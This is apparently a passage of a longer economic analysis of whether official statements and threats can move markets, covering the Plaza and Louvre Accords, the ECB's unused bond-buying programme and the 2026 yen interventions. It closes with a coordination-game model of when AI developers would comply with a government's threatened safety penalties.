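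The weighted sum also assumes that there is no bubble, in which people pay a high price only because they expect somebody else to pay a higher one later. That assumption was doubtful by early 1985, when some economists thought the dollar was in a bubble. If they were right, part of the dollar's price did not depend on expected fundamentals, and a statement could have lowered it without changing anyone's view of future policy.

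### Three channels

Economists distinguish three ways that official sales and statements can move an exchange rate. They differ mainly in what governments must be ready to do.

In the portfolio channel, the sale itself moves the exchange rate. After a sterilised sale of dollars for marks, private investors hold more dollar bonds and fewer mark bonds. If they see the two as carrying different risks, they will want a better return for holding the extra dollar bonds. They get it if the dollar falls now, because they can then expect it to fall less, or rise more, later. This would work without a threat, even if the sale stayed secret.

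But the portfolio channel is weak, because the stock of bonds is very large compared with what governments usually trade. Obstfeld calculates that in 1987, when Germany was buying dollars to slow the mark's rise, the Bundesbank's foreign assets grew by an amount equal to 9.4 percent of Germany's net public debt. The mark still rose sharply against the dollar. It might have risen further without the purchases, but Obstfeld doubts it, because economists had repeatedly failed to find a substantial portfolio effect in the data.

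In the policy channel, traders use an official statement or currency sale to infer what governments will do next. A central bank knows its own plans better than anyone, so if it sells its own currency, traders may infer that it intends to cut interest rates. They revise the fundamentals they expect in later months, and the exchange rate moves at once. This channel works only if the promise or threat is credible, because traders who don't believe that policy will change have no reason to revise their expectations.

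*Market Responses to Coordinated Central Bank Intervention* (Dominguez, 1990) sets two conditions for traders to believe an official signal about future policy. They must think that the central bank has inside knowledge of that policy, and that it has a reason to reveal this truthfully. The second condition is harder to meet, because a government that wants a cheaper currency this year benefits if traders expect lower interest rates, whether or not the cuts ever come. In the United States, the Treasury can order intervention but the Federal Reserve sets interest rates, so a dollar sale that seems to signal lower rates may reflect the wishes of officials who don't set them.

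Unlike a statement, selling dollars gives a government a financial reason to keep the dollar down. As Obstfeld points out, a government that sells dollars for marks will lose money if the dollar later rises. But for a large government, this reason is weak. Shortly after the Plaza meeting, Stephen Axilrod, a senior Federal Reserve official, told Congress that the net effect of the recent currency purchases on the budget "would be very small absolutely and relative to Treasury receipts". In Obstfeld's view, the Plaza statement got some of its credibility from the protectionist bills in Congress, which gave the administration its own reasons to want a lower dollar.

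Vagueness can also make a statement easier to believe. Obstfeld describes a 1989 model by Jeremy Stein in which traders don't know how much a government cares about the exchange rate compared with its goals at home. They ignore any exact target it announces, because every government would be tempted to adjust the figure slightly to its own advantage. They can believe a broad range, because to claim a different range a government would have to misstate its aims greatly, and the resulting exchange rate would not suit it. This may help explain why the Plaza ministers published a direction and kept their figures private, though they may simply have wanted to avoid being held to a number.

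Governments that act together may be more credible than one acting alone, because several central banks reveal more information than one and each would lose standing with the others if it bluffed. But Dominguez also argues that joint action can make bluffing easier. If the Federal Reserve alone buys dollars, traders can take this as a sign of tighter American monetary policy and check whether it follows. If the Federal Reserve and the Bundesbank buy dollars together, traders could equally expect looser German policy. The Federal Reserve can then do nothing and leave the Bundesbank to loosen policy. Traders faced this problem in practice, since the American, German and Japanese central banks intervened together on 81 of the 760 trading days from 1985 to 1987.

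In the coordination channel, a statement moves the exchange rate without telling traders anything new about policy. Suppose many traders already think the dollar is too high. None of them wants to sell alone, because the dollar may keep rising. By Frankel's figures, it rose another 17 percent between March 1984 and February 1985, after interest rates had stopped justifying the climb, so anyone who sold dollars in March 1984 because they were overpriced lost money for almost a year. Such traders need a reason to think that others will sell at the same time. A public statement by five governments gives them one, because they have all read it and know that the others have too.

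This channel requires the least from governments. They don't have to intend to change interest rates, or even to sell dollars, as long as traders expect one another to react. The channel works only if a large number of traders already doubt the price. A credible threat helps, because it gives traders one more reason to expect selling, but it isn't necessary.

Gagnon attributes part of the Plaza Accord's effect to the implied threat of further dollar sales. But if sterilised sales have little effect on the exchange rate by themselves, the threat of more should have moved it only if traders took the threat as a hint about interest rates and budgets, or expected it to make other traders sell.

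### The Dominguez and Frankel estimates

Kathryn Dominguez and Jeffrey Frankel tried to measure these effects in a series of studies published in 1993. They combined daily records of intervention by the Federal Reserve and the Bundesbank in the 1980s, which earlier researchers had mostly lacked, with newspaper reports of intervention and surveys of traders' exchange rate expectations. This let them separate the effect of changing the mix of bonds that investors hold from the effect of changing expectations, though the two usually occur together. A secret sale changes the mix of bonds but cannot change the expectations of people who don't know about it, while a newspaper report can change expectations even if the central bank never sold anything.

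Frankel reports that in ten of the eleven major episodes between 1985 and 1991, the dollar moved against the mark in the direction the authorities wanted over the following month. If each episode had been a coin toss, the chance of at least ten successes would have been about 0.6 percent. But currencies have trends, as the dollar did in 1985, and a currency that officials push in the direction it is already going will move their way more than half the time.

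Dominguez and Frankel estimated that, on average, a report of intervention changed traders' forecasts of the exchange rate a month ahead by 0.4 percent, and the exchange rate itself moved by nearly as much on the same day. The effect was about 0.8 percent when American officials announced the intervention explicitly, and smaller when the Federal Reserve Bank of New York merely let the banks it traded through pass on the news. They also found evidence of a portfolio effect, but only the effect on expectations was large.

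The 4 percent fall after the Plaza meeting was about five times the average response to an explicit American announcement. Anyone who uses the Plaza Accord to predict the effect of a typical official statement will expect far too much.

Frankel lists the conditions under which intervention was most likely to work, and 1985 met all of them. The most important is that traders hold weak views about what the currency is worth, as they tend to in a bubble. If they are confident of its value, governments cannot trade enough to change their minds. Surprise also seems to matter, because the first intervention in an episode had more effect than those on the following days. Intervention also worked better when it was public rather than secret, and when several major central banks took part, particularly if the United States was one of them.

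These conditions fit the policy and coordination channels much better than the portfolio channel. Investors who must hold an extra billion dollars of bonds should react the same way whether or not the sale surprised them, and whichever central bank made it. Choosing between the other two channels is harder. American participation might matter because only the Federal Reserve can change American interest rates, or because traders everywhere pay attention to American statements.

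Klein and Rosengren found evidence for the condition about joint action in newspaper reports of intervention and the daily exchange rate between the dollar and the mark. Between the Plaza meeting and May 1986, the Federal Reserve and the Bundesbank intervened together on nine days, and the dollar fell significantly. The Bundesbank intervened alone on nineteen days, with no significant effect. However, most of the joint sales came just after the Plaza announcement, when traders were still reacting to it, so some of the apparent benefit of acting together may have come from the announcement.

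### Intervention by words alone

By the 2000s, the American, European and Japanese authorities had come to rely mainly on talk to influence exchange rates, according to Marcel Fratzscher (2008) in *Communication and exchange rate policy*. In what economists call oral intervention, an official says that a currency is too strong or too weak, or hints at intervention, but the authorities may never buy or sell currency. Of the methods used to influence exchange rates, this is the closest to trying to change behaviour by statement alone.

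In a 2004 working paper for the European Central Bank, Fratzscher collected such statements from news agency reports and compared them with movements in the dollar against the euro and the yen. On the days when officials spoke, the exchange rate tended to move the way they wanted. Statements had a much larger effect when they departed from the official line traders were used to, which is consistent with Frankel's point about surprise. Official statements also tended to reduce volatility, whereas actual intervention increased it.

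A drawback of this approach is that exchange rates are volatile, so a single day's movement may mean little. In later work, Fratzscher also grouped statements made close together into single events and looked at what happened afterwards. In *Oral Interventions Versus Actual Interventions in Fx Markets*, Fratzscher (2008) found that both statements and actual trades were highly successful over the short to medium run. Their success depended on market conditions and on whether policymakers in different countries coordinated, but had little to do with monetary policy.

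If official statements move a currency equally well whether or not interest rates are moving the same way, it is harder to argue that they work by revealing future interest rates, and the coordination channel looks more plausible. But this is not conclusive, because traders can react to a signal about policy that later turns out to be false. Researchers also have to decide which remarks in news reports count as attempts to move a currency, and a journalist may be more likely to report a finance minister's passing comment if the currency has just moved. Studies differ on whether the European Central Bank's early efforts to talk up the euro raised its value or only made it more volatile.

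*When is foreign exchange intervention effective?* (Fratzscher, Gloede and colleagues, 2018), the largest study of intervention, uses daily records of sterilised intervention from 33 central banks between 1995 and 2011, including 23 that do not publish such data. It groups interventions in the same direction into one episode if they were no more than ten trading days apart. It counts an episode as a success if the exchange rate moved the intended way during the episode. For comparison, it creates placebo episodes by picking days without intervention and assigning each a direction at random.

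In countries with freely floating currencies, 61 percent of 95 episodes succeeded, compared with 48 percent of the placebo episodes. The difference is modest but unlikely to be chance. Even a tiny move in the right direction counted as a success. The researchers estimate that the success rate could reach about 80 percent if the intervention was very large, followed the existing trend and pushed the currency toward its long-run value. A very large intervention would be, for example, 0.4 percent of national output a day, which for the United States in those years was about $46 billion, far more than it has ever been willing to trade in a day.

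To measure the effect of words, Fratzscher and colleagues searched press reports for comments by central banks and finance ministers during each episode. Episodes with official comments were about 9 percentage points more likely to move the exchange rate the intended way than those without. The estimated difference rose to about 22 points when financial markets were unusually turbulent. Comments also helped more in countries that had not announced their type of exchange rate policy, as one would expect if traders used the comments to work out what the authorities wanted.

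These figures don't isolate the effect of words, because the comments accompanied trades. The data include only about 20 cases in which officials spoke but did not trade, too few to analyse. Trades without comment are also rare in the countries where they would be most useful for comparison. Officials commented during 97 percent of episodes in countries with floating currencies and more than 99 percent in countries with loosely managed ones, which leaves about seven silent episodes across both groups. Most silent episodes come from countries that keep their currency within a narrow band, where the market is very different from the one in dollars and marks.

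### Governments choose their moments

All these studies face the same objection. Governments do not intervene or speak on random days, so the days when they do may differ from other days in ways that affect the exchange rate. Researchers running a medical trial can avoid this problem by choosing at random which patients get the drug, but nobody has randomized official statements about the dollar.

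The resulting error could understate or overstate how often intervention works. In about two-thirds of the episodes that Fratzscher and colleagues studied, central banks were acting against the recent trend, so slowing a currency's rise without reversing it would have counted as a failure. On the other hand, experienced officials may wait until the market is about to turn anyway, and then get the credit. They also choose when to stop. A central bank that keeps intervening until the exchange rate moves its way is more likely to be counted as successful, even if the intervention didn't cause the move.

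Fratzscher and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching each real episode with placebo episodes from the same country, when the currency was about as far from its long-run average and had recently moved by about as much. After matching, the advantage of intervening in floating currencies rose from 13 percentage points to 25, which suggests the simple comparison understated the effect. They also found no systematic change in interest rates on the days of intervention, so monetary policy on those days is unlikely to explain the results.

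Matching can only account for differences that researchers can measure, not for what officials knew about the market's mood that morning or about economic news due the following week. It also compares intervention with no intervention, rather than comparing interventions that came with a statement to those that didn't. Fratzscher and colleagues accept that officials may choose to speak when they think the market needs extra guidance. The 9-point advantage of speaking is therefore a correlation, and some of it may reflect when officials choose to speak.

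## How long the effect lasted without further action

The dollar never returned close to its pre-Plaza level, which it should have done if words alone had moved it in 1985 and their effect had then worn off. On the Friday before the Plaza meeting, a dollar bought about 239 yen or 2.85 marks. It then fell, with interruptions, for more than two years, to about 121 yen and 1.57 marks around the start of 1988. In the recovery that followed, it reached only about 160 yen and 2.04 marks, a third below its pre-Plaza level against the yen and more than a quarter below it against the mark.

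Indexes that average many currencies show the same pattern. Bordo and colleagues find that by early 1987 the dollar had lost nearly all its gains from 1981 to 1985. Yale economist Stephen Roach uses an inflation-adjusted index from the Bank for International Settlements that compares the dollar with the currencies of 27 economies. On that index, the dollar peaked in February 1985 and bottomed out in 1989–90. The dollar reached its low against the yen even later, at under 80 yen in April 1995, and only then began a rise that lasted for years. The popular idea that the Plaza effect later reversed is therefore wrong about the dollar.

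The effect of the Plaza statement came closest to wearing off in October 1985, when the dollar briefly rose 3 percent against the mark after the Seoul meetings produced no new policies. The dollar rose because governments had not taken the further action that the statement had promised or hinted at.

Between mid-November 1985 and February 1987 the United States intervened only twice, in very small amounts, yet the dollar fell throughout 1986. Interest rates were falling too, so the dollar's decline does not by itself show that the statement was still working. In late February 1986, Volcker opposed a cut in the discount rate but was outvoted, with four of the Board's seven members in favour. He threatened to resign, and the Board agreed to wait for other countries. Germany, France, Japan and the United States cut rates together on 6 and 7 March, and the Federal Reserve cut three more times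 by late August. Joint cuts should have done little to exchange rates, since they leave the gap between countries' rates much as it was, but the United States made the last two cuts alone, which could have weakened the dollar.

By March 1986 Japanese officials already thought the Accord had been a mistake, because the yen kept rising and small exporters were complaining. Japan and other countries bought substantial amounts of dollars that year but could not stop the decline their statement had helped to cause. This is hard to explain if the dollar was falling mainly because governments had said they wanted it to.

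### What an unkept promise would look like

In the earlier hypothetical exchange-rate example, traders saw a 60 percent chance that governments would cause a lasting 10 percent change after one year. The dollar fell 4.2 percent at first and was down 5.8 percent by month eleven. If the governments did nothing at the end of the year, the dollar would recover all of that loss immediately. A researcher who stopped collecting data in month eleven would conclude that the statement had a lasting and growing effect.

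Most official statements don't name a date, so their effect should fade gradually if no action follows. If the chance that the governments are serious is still 0.6, and serious governments are equally likely to act in any of the next twelve months, the dollar falls 5.0 percent at first. Each month without action then makes a bluff more likely. Serious governments would have acted within six months half the time, so by then the original 0.6 has shrunk to 0.3, against 0.4 for a bluff. The chance that the governments are serious is now 0.3 divided by 0.7, or about 0.43, and the dollar is down 3.9 percent. It is down 2.6 percent after nine months and back where it began after twelve.

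The dollar followed neither path after 1985. The calculations assume that no action followed the statement, but traders in 1986 could see central banks cutting rates.

### The Louvre Accord

On 22 February 1987, ministers from the G5 and Canada met at the Louvre in Paris, judged that the dollar had fallen far enough, and agreed to "foster stability of exchange rates around current levels". The governments' aim had changed since the Plaza, so the end of their push for a cheaper dollar shouldn't be counted as the Plaza statement losing its effect.

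Japan promised to cut its discount rate and expand its budget, Germany promised to enlarge the tax cuts it had planned for 1988, and the United States promised to keep to its deficit targets. Funabashi reports that the governments again set secret ranges for exchange rates, centred on 1.825 marks and 153.5 yen to the dollar. Central banks could intervene if a rate moved 2.5 percent from the centre, and had to consult on changing their policies if it moved 5 percent. It is unclear how seriously the delegates took these ranges, and Baker denied a month later that the governments had set any.

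The ranges soon failed. In March, trade tensions with Japan sent the dollar below 150 yen. Over eleven consecutive trading days, the United States used yen to buy about $3 billion, nearly as much as it had sold in the whole Plaza episode. On 6 April the governments moved the centre of the yen range down to 146. The United States bought another $1 billion by the end of the month, with little obvious effect.

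The dollar steadied when interest rates moved in its favor. In late April, Volcker said that the Federal Reserve had "snugged up" rates to support it, and Japan's prime minister said that the Bank of Japan would ease. The Bundesbank also lowered the rates at which it supplied money to German banks. By early August the dollar was so strong that the United States was selling it again.

In the autumn, German and Japanese interest rates rose because money growth in both countries was above target. Baker complained publicly that this broke the Louvre agreement, and reportedly threatened Germany with an even weaker dollar. On 19 October the American stock market crashed. The Federal Reserve supplied banks with money and cut its target for overnight interest rates by half a point, and the dollar dropped sharply. Meanwhile, the Federal Reserve's currency desk was buying dollars, which shrinks the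 money supply unless the central bank offsets it. Robert Forrestal, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, told colleagues he found this "a little anomalous".

Between late March 1987 and late January 1988 the United States bought nearly $10 billion, about three times what it had sold after the Plaza. On 22 December the G7 governments also said that a further fall in the dollar could be counterproductive. Traders were unconvinced because they could see that defending the dollar would take higher American interest rates, and that the Federal Reserve would not raise them when people feared a recession.

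Bordo and colleagues count 33 days between April 1985 and April 1988 when the United States bought dollars with marks. They find that the dollar rose on only 11 of those days, compared with about 14 expected by chance. On another 11 days it fell by less than it had the day before, compared with about five expected by chance. The purchases may have slowed the dollar's fall, but they did not reverse it.

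Barry Eichengreen of the University of California, Berkeley, blames the failure on a lack of follow-through. In Caixin Global's *Exchange Lessons from the Plaza, 30 Years On*, he writes that the United States never delivered the deficit reduction it had promised at the Louvre, and that the other governments were equally reluctant to spend more. That is a fair account of the budget promises, but the dollar's drop after the crash was different, because the Federal Reserve was dealing with an emergency at home and would probably have cut rates whatever the governments had said in Paris. Interest rates are also consistent with the dollar's recovery, which began in 1988, when the Federal Reserve was raising its main rate from 6.5 toward 9.75 percent.

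### The case that only policy lasts

Richard Clarida, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, accepts in *The Real Lessons From the Plaza and Louvre Accords* (2025) that intervention can signal what governments intend and move exchange rates for a time, but argues that lasting change needs supporting monetary and fiscal policy. He points out that the Federal Reserve cut interest rates from 12 to 6 percent between October 1984 and December 1986, and that later budget measures reduced the American deficit by nearly 40 percent.

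The dollar kept rising for about four months after October 1984, so it did not follow the rate cuts "in near lockstep", as Clarida claims. The years 1987 to 1989 offer better evidence of a link between the dollar and American interest rates. The dollar steadied as rates rose, fell when the Federal Reserve eased after the 1987 crash, and recovered as rates rose again.

Clarida and Eichengreen also seem to contradict each other about the American budget, mostly because the deficit fell sharply in fiscal year 1987 and then barely changed in 1988. Fiscal 1987 was already under way when the ministers met at the Louvre, and the new promise was about 1988.

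Roach goes further and calls intervention in huge markets "a fool's game". The Plaza Accord came seven months after the dollar's peak and the Louvre Accord came long before its trough, so neither coincided with a turning point. This is stronger evidence against the Louvre, which was supposed to stop the dollar's fall, than against the Plaza, where the ministers asked only for "further" movement in the direction the dollar was already going.

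Roach also argues that even very large official purchases are tiny beside world currency trading, which averaged about $9.5 trillion a day in 2025. But those who credit the Plaza's message don't rely on the size of the sales, and Roach grants that small operations can at least signal that more intervention is coming.

### A threat the European Central Bank never used

The best evidence that words can have a lasting effect comes from the government bond market. In the summer of 2012, investors feared that Spain or Italy might default or leave the euro. The yield on ten-year Spanish government bonds, the annual return investors demanded for holding them, rose above 7.5 percent. On 26 July Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and yields fell. A week later the ECB gave few details of its plans, and the Spanish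 yield rose back above 7 percent.

The ECB announced the details of the programme, called Outright Monetary Transactions, on 6 September. It would buy government bonds with one to three years left to run, with no limit fixed in advance, if the country had accepted conditions from the euro area's bailout fund. The ECB has never bought a bond under the programme.

Carlo Altavilla, Domenico Giannone and Michele Lenza estimated in a 2014 paper, *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of the OMT Announcements*, that the announcements lowered two-year Italian and Spanish yields by about 2 percentage points. Two-year German and French yields did not change, which suggests that investors were reacting to the threat rather than to a general fall in interest rates. The effect did not fade. The ten-year Spanish yield was a little over 4 percent at the end of 2013 and below 2 percent a year later.

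The ECB's threat doesn't account for all of that. In the same period, European governments were setting up a permanent bailout fund and common bank supervision, and the ECB was cutting interest rates. From March 2015 the ECB also bought huge amounts of government bonds under a different programme, so low yields after that are little evidence of what the unused programme did. Still, the threat lasted for more than two years without a purchase. Roach invokes Draghi's promise to suggest that the US Treasury would have to do far more to support the yen, but the ECB got its result without buying any bonds under the programme it had threatened to use.

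The effect of the ECB's announcement could last without further action because the fear of default was partly self-fulfilling. A government that owes 100 percent of national output ends up paying 7 percent of output a year in interest if it gradually refinances its debt at 7 percent, and 4 percent if it refinances at 4. If investors expect a default, they demand a higher yield, which makes default more likely. If they trust the ECB to step in, the yield falls and the government can afford its debts. The announcement therefore improved the government finances that investors were worried about. In 1985 the feedback ran the other way, because traders sold dollars in expectation of lower American interest rates, and the falling dollar made Volcker and most of his colleagues less willing to cut them.

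### The yen in 2026

On 23 January 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, acting for the Treasury, asked banks what price they would quote for dollars against yen. This is called a rate check, and although it is even weaker than a statement, traders often take it as a sign that official trading is about to start. *NY Fed carried out dollar/yen rate checks, source says* (Chavez-Dreyfuss, 2026) reported that the dollar fell from about 157.50 yen at midday to 155.66 that afternoon. The New York Fed's first-quarter report puts the yen's gain for the whole day at 1.7 percent, about twice the average effect Dominguez and Frankel found for an explicit American announcement. Surprise probably helped, since officials at Japanese banks called an American rate check "unheard of", according to Adnkronos' *Japan Asked Fed to Conduct Jan. Rate Check*.

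The dollar kept falling, to 152.20 yen on 27 January, though it was also weakening against other currencies. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was "absolutely not" intervening, and the yen fell (Bloomberg, *Dollar Rises as Fed Steady; Yen Drops*). The United States bought no yen that quarter. By the end of March the yen had lost all its gains, and the dollar was at nearly 159 yen, higher than immediately before the rate check. Some of the loss was unrelated to credibility, because war between the United States and Iran had pushed up oil prices, which hurts a country that imports as much energy as Japan.

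By late July the dollar was close to 164 yen, and this time the governments bought yen. According to *US Treasury bought yen in July; Fed made no solo FX interventions* (Dey, 2026), the yen rose 2.3 percent on 30 July, the day press reports of a second rate check emerged. The rise can't be attributed to the rate check, because Japan bought almost 8 trillion yen that same day, as *Japan Details ¥15.4 trillion in Yen-Buying Intervention for Third Quarter* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports. On 31 July Japan bought another 5.6 trillion, and the United States also bought yen.

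The American share was very small, about $0.5 billion, although a news photograph taken that day showed a to-do list on which Bessent seemed to be considering purchases of $5 billion to $10 billion. Mansabdar (2026), in *Yen Intervention Raises Spectre of a Plaza Accord Remake*, describes the first day's move as short-lived. The dollar fell from around 163 yen to 159 and soon returned to about 161. On the second day, with less Japanese money but open American participation, it fell to 157 and stayed down longer. This fits the earlier finding that intervention works better when the United States takes part, although the second day's buying may also have benefited from the first.

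| Date in 2026 | Yen per dollar | Official action |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January, midday | About 157.50 | None yet |
| 27 January | 152.20 | Rate check four days earlier, no purchase |
| 28 July | 163.87 | None for the yen by the United States |
| 3 August | About 155 | Three days of Japanese purchases, one American |
| 12 November | Close to 160 | Warnings from Japan |
| 2 December | 160.82 | Further warnings |

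The figures for 27 January, 28 July and 2 December are closing rates from Morningstar's *Dollar Loses 0.01% to 160.82 Yen* (2026). The dollar fell by roughly nine yen around the purchases, and about three yen of that fall remained after four months. This was a better result than January's, but it took 15.4 trillion yen, or about $96 billion.

Officials kept talking after the buying stopped. Bessent said on 2 August that the United States "will not hesitate" to join further intervention. Japan's top currency official said in November that it was "too early to forget" the summer's operation, and Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama repeated on 2 December that Japan was ready for decisive action. Katayama and Bessent held a 25-minute video call the next day. *US–Japan Finance Ministers' Talks* (Park, 2026) reports that the yen was almost unchanged afterwards.

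These warnings may have slowed the yen's fall, but nobody knows how far it would have fallen without them. Interest rates also worked against them. The Bank of Japan raised its rate to 1.25 percent in September, but American rates were still more than three points higher, and Xinhua's *Japan finance chief warns of decisive action as yen falls* (2026) attributes the December drop to expectations that the Federal Reserve would raise rates again.

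### When an unused threat keeps its force

An unused threat stays credible longest when even a government that meant it would have had no reason to act yet. The ECB had promised to buy bonds only if a country got into trouble and accepted its conditions, so while yields stayed low, investors had no reason to doubt the promise just because the ECB wasn't buying. But when a government hints that policy is about to change, each month without a change is evidence that it was bluffing. Japan's warnings were conditional too, but by December the yen had again weakened past 160 to the dollar, a level that OMFIF's *Japan's yen intervention and unusual US support* (2026) described as Japan's "seeming line in the sand". Traders who saw no yen purchases at that level had some reason to doubt the next warning.

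The government also has to be able to keep acting for as long as anyone resists. The ECB can create euros and the United States can create dollars, so neither can run out of what it has threatened to sell or spend. But a government that wants to support its own currency has to buy it with foreign currency, which can run out. Eichengreen draws this lesson by comparing 1985, when the United States had plenty of dollars to sell, with 1987, when it had limited foreign currency to buy them back. Japan has large reserves but holds much of them in American government bonds. Selling those bonds to buy yen tends to raise American interest rates, which makes the dollar more attractive and partly offsets the effect of the purchase.

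For the effect to last, other policies must not work against it. In August 2026, Setser wrote in *Why the U.S. Intervened to Prop Up Japan’s Yen* that a credible threat to intervene and a series of Japanese rate rises should together stabilise the yen. Only one rise had followed by early December. The Louvre governments had the same difficulty after the crash, when traders could tell that the United States would put its domestic economy first when setting interest rates.

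Finally, the effect of a threat is more likely to last if giving in to it removes the reason for resisting it. Once Spanish yields had fallen, Spain was a safer borrower, so investors who had bought its bonds because of the ECB had a second reason to keep them. Traders who buy yen because of a warning from Tokyo gain no second reason to hold it. The yen still pays over three percentage points less interest than the dollar, so they give up interest for as long as they wait for Tokyo to act.

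## How an AI developer's response differs from a currency trader's

In September 1985, traders could act on the G5 statement without caring what the governments wanted. Suppose a bank held $100 million on the Monday morning after the statement, and its traders expected the dollar to fall 4 percent by the evening. They would save the bank about $4 million by selling at once, but nothing if they waited until everyone else had sold. Every trader who believed the statement had a reason to sell before the others, and their rush to sell produced the fall the ministers had asked for.

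An AI developer usually loses something by holding back while its rivals do not, and this loss is called the first-mover cost. If it delays a model for three months of safety tests while the others carry on, customers can switch to a better model, researchers can leave for a company with more ambitious projects, and investors can back whichever company is growing faster.

Traders, like developers, can be hurt by acting alone, as those who sold dollars too early in 1984 were. But once a trader expects others to sell, the best time to sell is just before they do. A developer that expects its rivals to hold back has no reason to go first, and may do better by waiting to see whether they hold back.

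### When complying pays

Suppose a government hints that it will penalise developers that don't take some safety measure. A developer that cares only about expected costs should comply if:

pL ≥ c + (1 − π)g

- p is the chance that the government carries out its threat.
- L is what the developer loses if the government does so.
- c is the direct cost of complying, such as staff time and delayed sales.
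- π is the chance, in the developer's own estimate, that its rivals comply.
- g is the first-mover cost.

The left side is the expected penalty for ignoring the threat. The right side is the expected cost of complying, which includes the first-mover cost only if rivals carry on.

In an invented example, a demanding measure, such as a long delay before releasing a new model, would cost a developer $0.5 billion directly, plus $4 billion if rivals don't comply. The penalty for ignoring the threat would be $10 billion, and the developer sees a 10 percent chance of it, so ignoring the threat has an expected cost of $1 billion. If π is the probability that rivals comply, complying has an expected cost of 0.5 + 4(1 − π) billion dollars. The developer should comply only if this is no more than $1 billion, which requires π to be at least 87.5 percent.

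That requires a lot of confidence in competitors. Suppose there are five, each decides independently, and moving first puts the developer at a disadvantage unless all five comply. The developer then has to be about 97 percent sure that each one will comply. In practice their decisions would be linked, because each is watching the others, so the developer may not need to be as sure of each one.

If the developer is less sure of its rivals, the government's threat has to be much more credible:

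| Believed chance that rivals comply (π) | Lowest chance of the penalty at which complying pays (p) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 45% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 87.5% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

Hiring an outside auditor is a much easier decision. If the auditor costs $20 million and no customers leave as a result, g is zero, and the developer should hire one as long as the chance of the $10 billion penalty is at least 0.2 percent. A threat that almost nobody believes could therefore get every company to hire an auditor, while one fifty times as likely to be carried out might not get any of them to delay a model.

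The rule assumes that complying protects the company from the penalty. This is reasonable if the government punishes companies one by one, for example by refusing to buy from them. But if the threat is a law covering the whole industry, one company's compliance may do little to prevent it. That company would bear the burden of complying and face the law anyway, so it has less reason to comply than the rule suggests.

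### How large the first-mover cost might be

Share prices are some indirect evidence of what a developer loses by falling behind. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) examines how markets responded to two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and the later Kimi K3. After the Kimi release, the largest losses fell on direct competitors that had no other equally strong business. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, lost 35.1 percent of its value. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, which also run large AI laboratories but have big businesses elsewhere, had no significant losses.

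By the same reasoning, the first-mover cost should be higher for OpenAI or Anthropic, which depend on their models, than for Google or Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising. A threat that persuades Google might therefore fail with OpenAI. The evidence is loose, since other major news came out around both releases. A rival's leap forward is also not quite the same as a company's own decision to wait, though either one leaves customers comparing an older model with a newer one.

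The loss from restraint also depends on how long it lasts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a worldwide halt, so they have no reason to exaggerate what a pause by one country can achieve. If they are right, a pause of a few weeks would use up only part of the American lead, but a year's pause would erase it.

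### What a joint statement can do without a stronger threat

In the example, the developer faces a 10 percent chance of a penalty. Complying saves it $0.5 billion if it expects every rival to comply, but costs it $3.5 billion if it expects none to. So whether the companies all comply or all carry on, none of them would gain by changing course alone. They would all prefer everyone to comply, but each will comply only if it expects the others to.

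Economists call this a coordination game. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) analyses a version in which many people decide whether to invest in a project. Investing pays θ − 1 + l, where l is the share of others who invest and θ measures how good the project is in itself. Not investing pays nothing.

The developer's decision has the same form. Its gain from complying is pL − c − (1 − π)g. Dividing by g gives (pL − c)/g − 1 + π, so θ is (pL − c)/g, and π takes the place of l. In the example, θ is 0.5/4 = 0.125.

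When everyone knows θ exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, both outcomes are possible and the theory doesn't predict which will happen. Morris and Shin then suppose that each player has only a slightly inaccurate private estimate of θ. In that case the theory predicts a single outcome, in which players invest if their estimate is above one half and otherwise stay out.

A developer whose estimate of θ is exactly at the point where companies switch from ignoring the threat to complying doesn't know whether a given rival's estimate is above or below its own, so it puts the chance that the rival complies at one half. Complying is worthwhile only if θ + π is at least 1, so with π at 0.5, the switching point must be θ = 0.5. This holds however small the errors in the estimates are.

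The developers in the example are at 0.125, far below that point, and all of them would ignore the threat. The government could raise θ to 0.5 by increasing the probability of the penalty from 10 to 25 percent. It could also leave the threat unchanged and reduce the first-mover cost from $4 billion to $1 billion, perhaps by asking for a shorter delay.

A joint public statement offers another way, because each company learns from it what the others have heard. Morris and Shin cite Michael Chwe's study of television advertising during the Super Bowl, the most watched sports event in the United States. Advertisers pay more per viewer to reach that audience, and those who do tend to sell things that people want partly because others have them, such as beer or a particular kind of computer. Sellers of batteries have no such reason to pay extra. Super Bowl viewers know that millions of others have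 just seen the same advertisement, which they could not know about a letter in the post.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, calculate how much more weight people give a public announcement when they want to match each other. Suppose each person has one private and one public piece of information, equally accurate, and must choose a number. If people want only to be right, they give each piece a weight of one half. If they put a weight of 0.75 on matching others and 0.25 on being right, they give the public information a weight of 80 percent. This is reasonable, because public information is the better guide to what others will do, but it also makes people overreact to an announcement that turns out to be wrong.

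The best theoretical case for influencing AI developers with a joint statement is that it could make each developer more confident that its rivals will comply. In the example, raising that confidence from 50 to 90 percent would make complying worthwhile even if the chance of a penalty stayed at 10 percent, so the government would not have to be any more willing to act.

But a public statement can also lower that confidence, because each company can see who has not signed and knows that its rivals can see it too. Around the time of the White House accord, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Every American developer could infer that its own commitments would not bind Chinese companies. In the 2000 model, both outcomes become possible again when public information is accurate enough compared with private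 information, so a clear joint statement can make compliance possible without making it certain.

There is also a more basic problem. The rule leaves out anything a developer might gain by carrying on while its rivals hold back, such as winning their customers. Call this gain h. The developer should then comply only if:

pL ≥ c + (1 − π)g + πh

In the example, a developer that is certain its rivals will comply saves $0.5 billion by joining them. If it could make more than that by continuing, it would continue even if it trusted them completely. If h is as large as g, the value of π makes no difference. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described, and solving it requires a larger or more likely penalty, or a smaller reward for defecting, rather than more confidence that rivals will comply.

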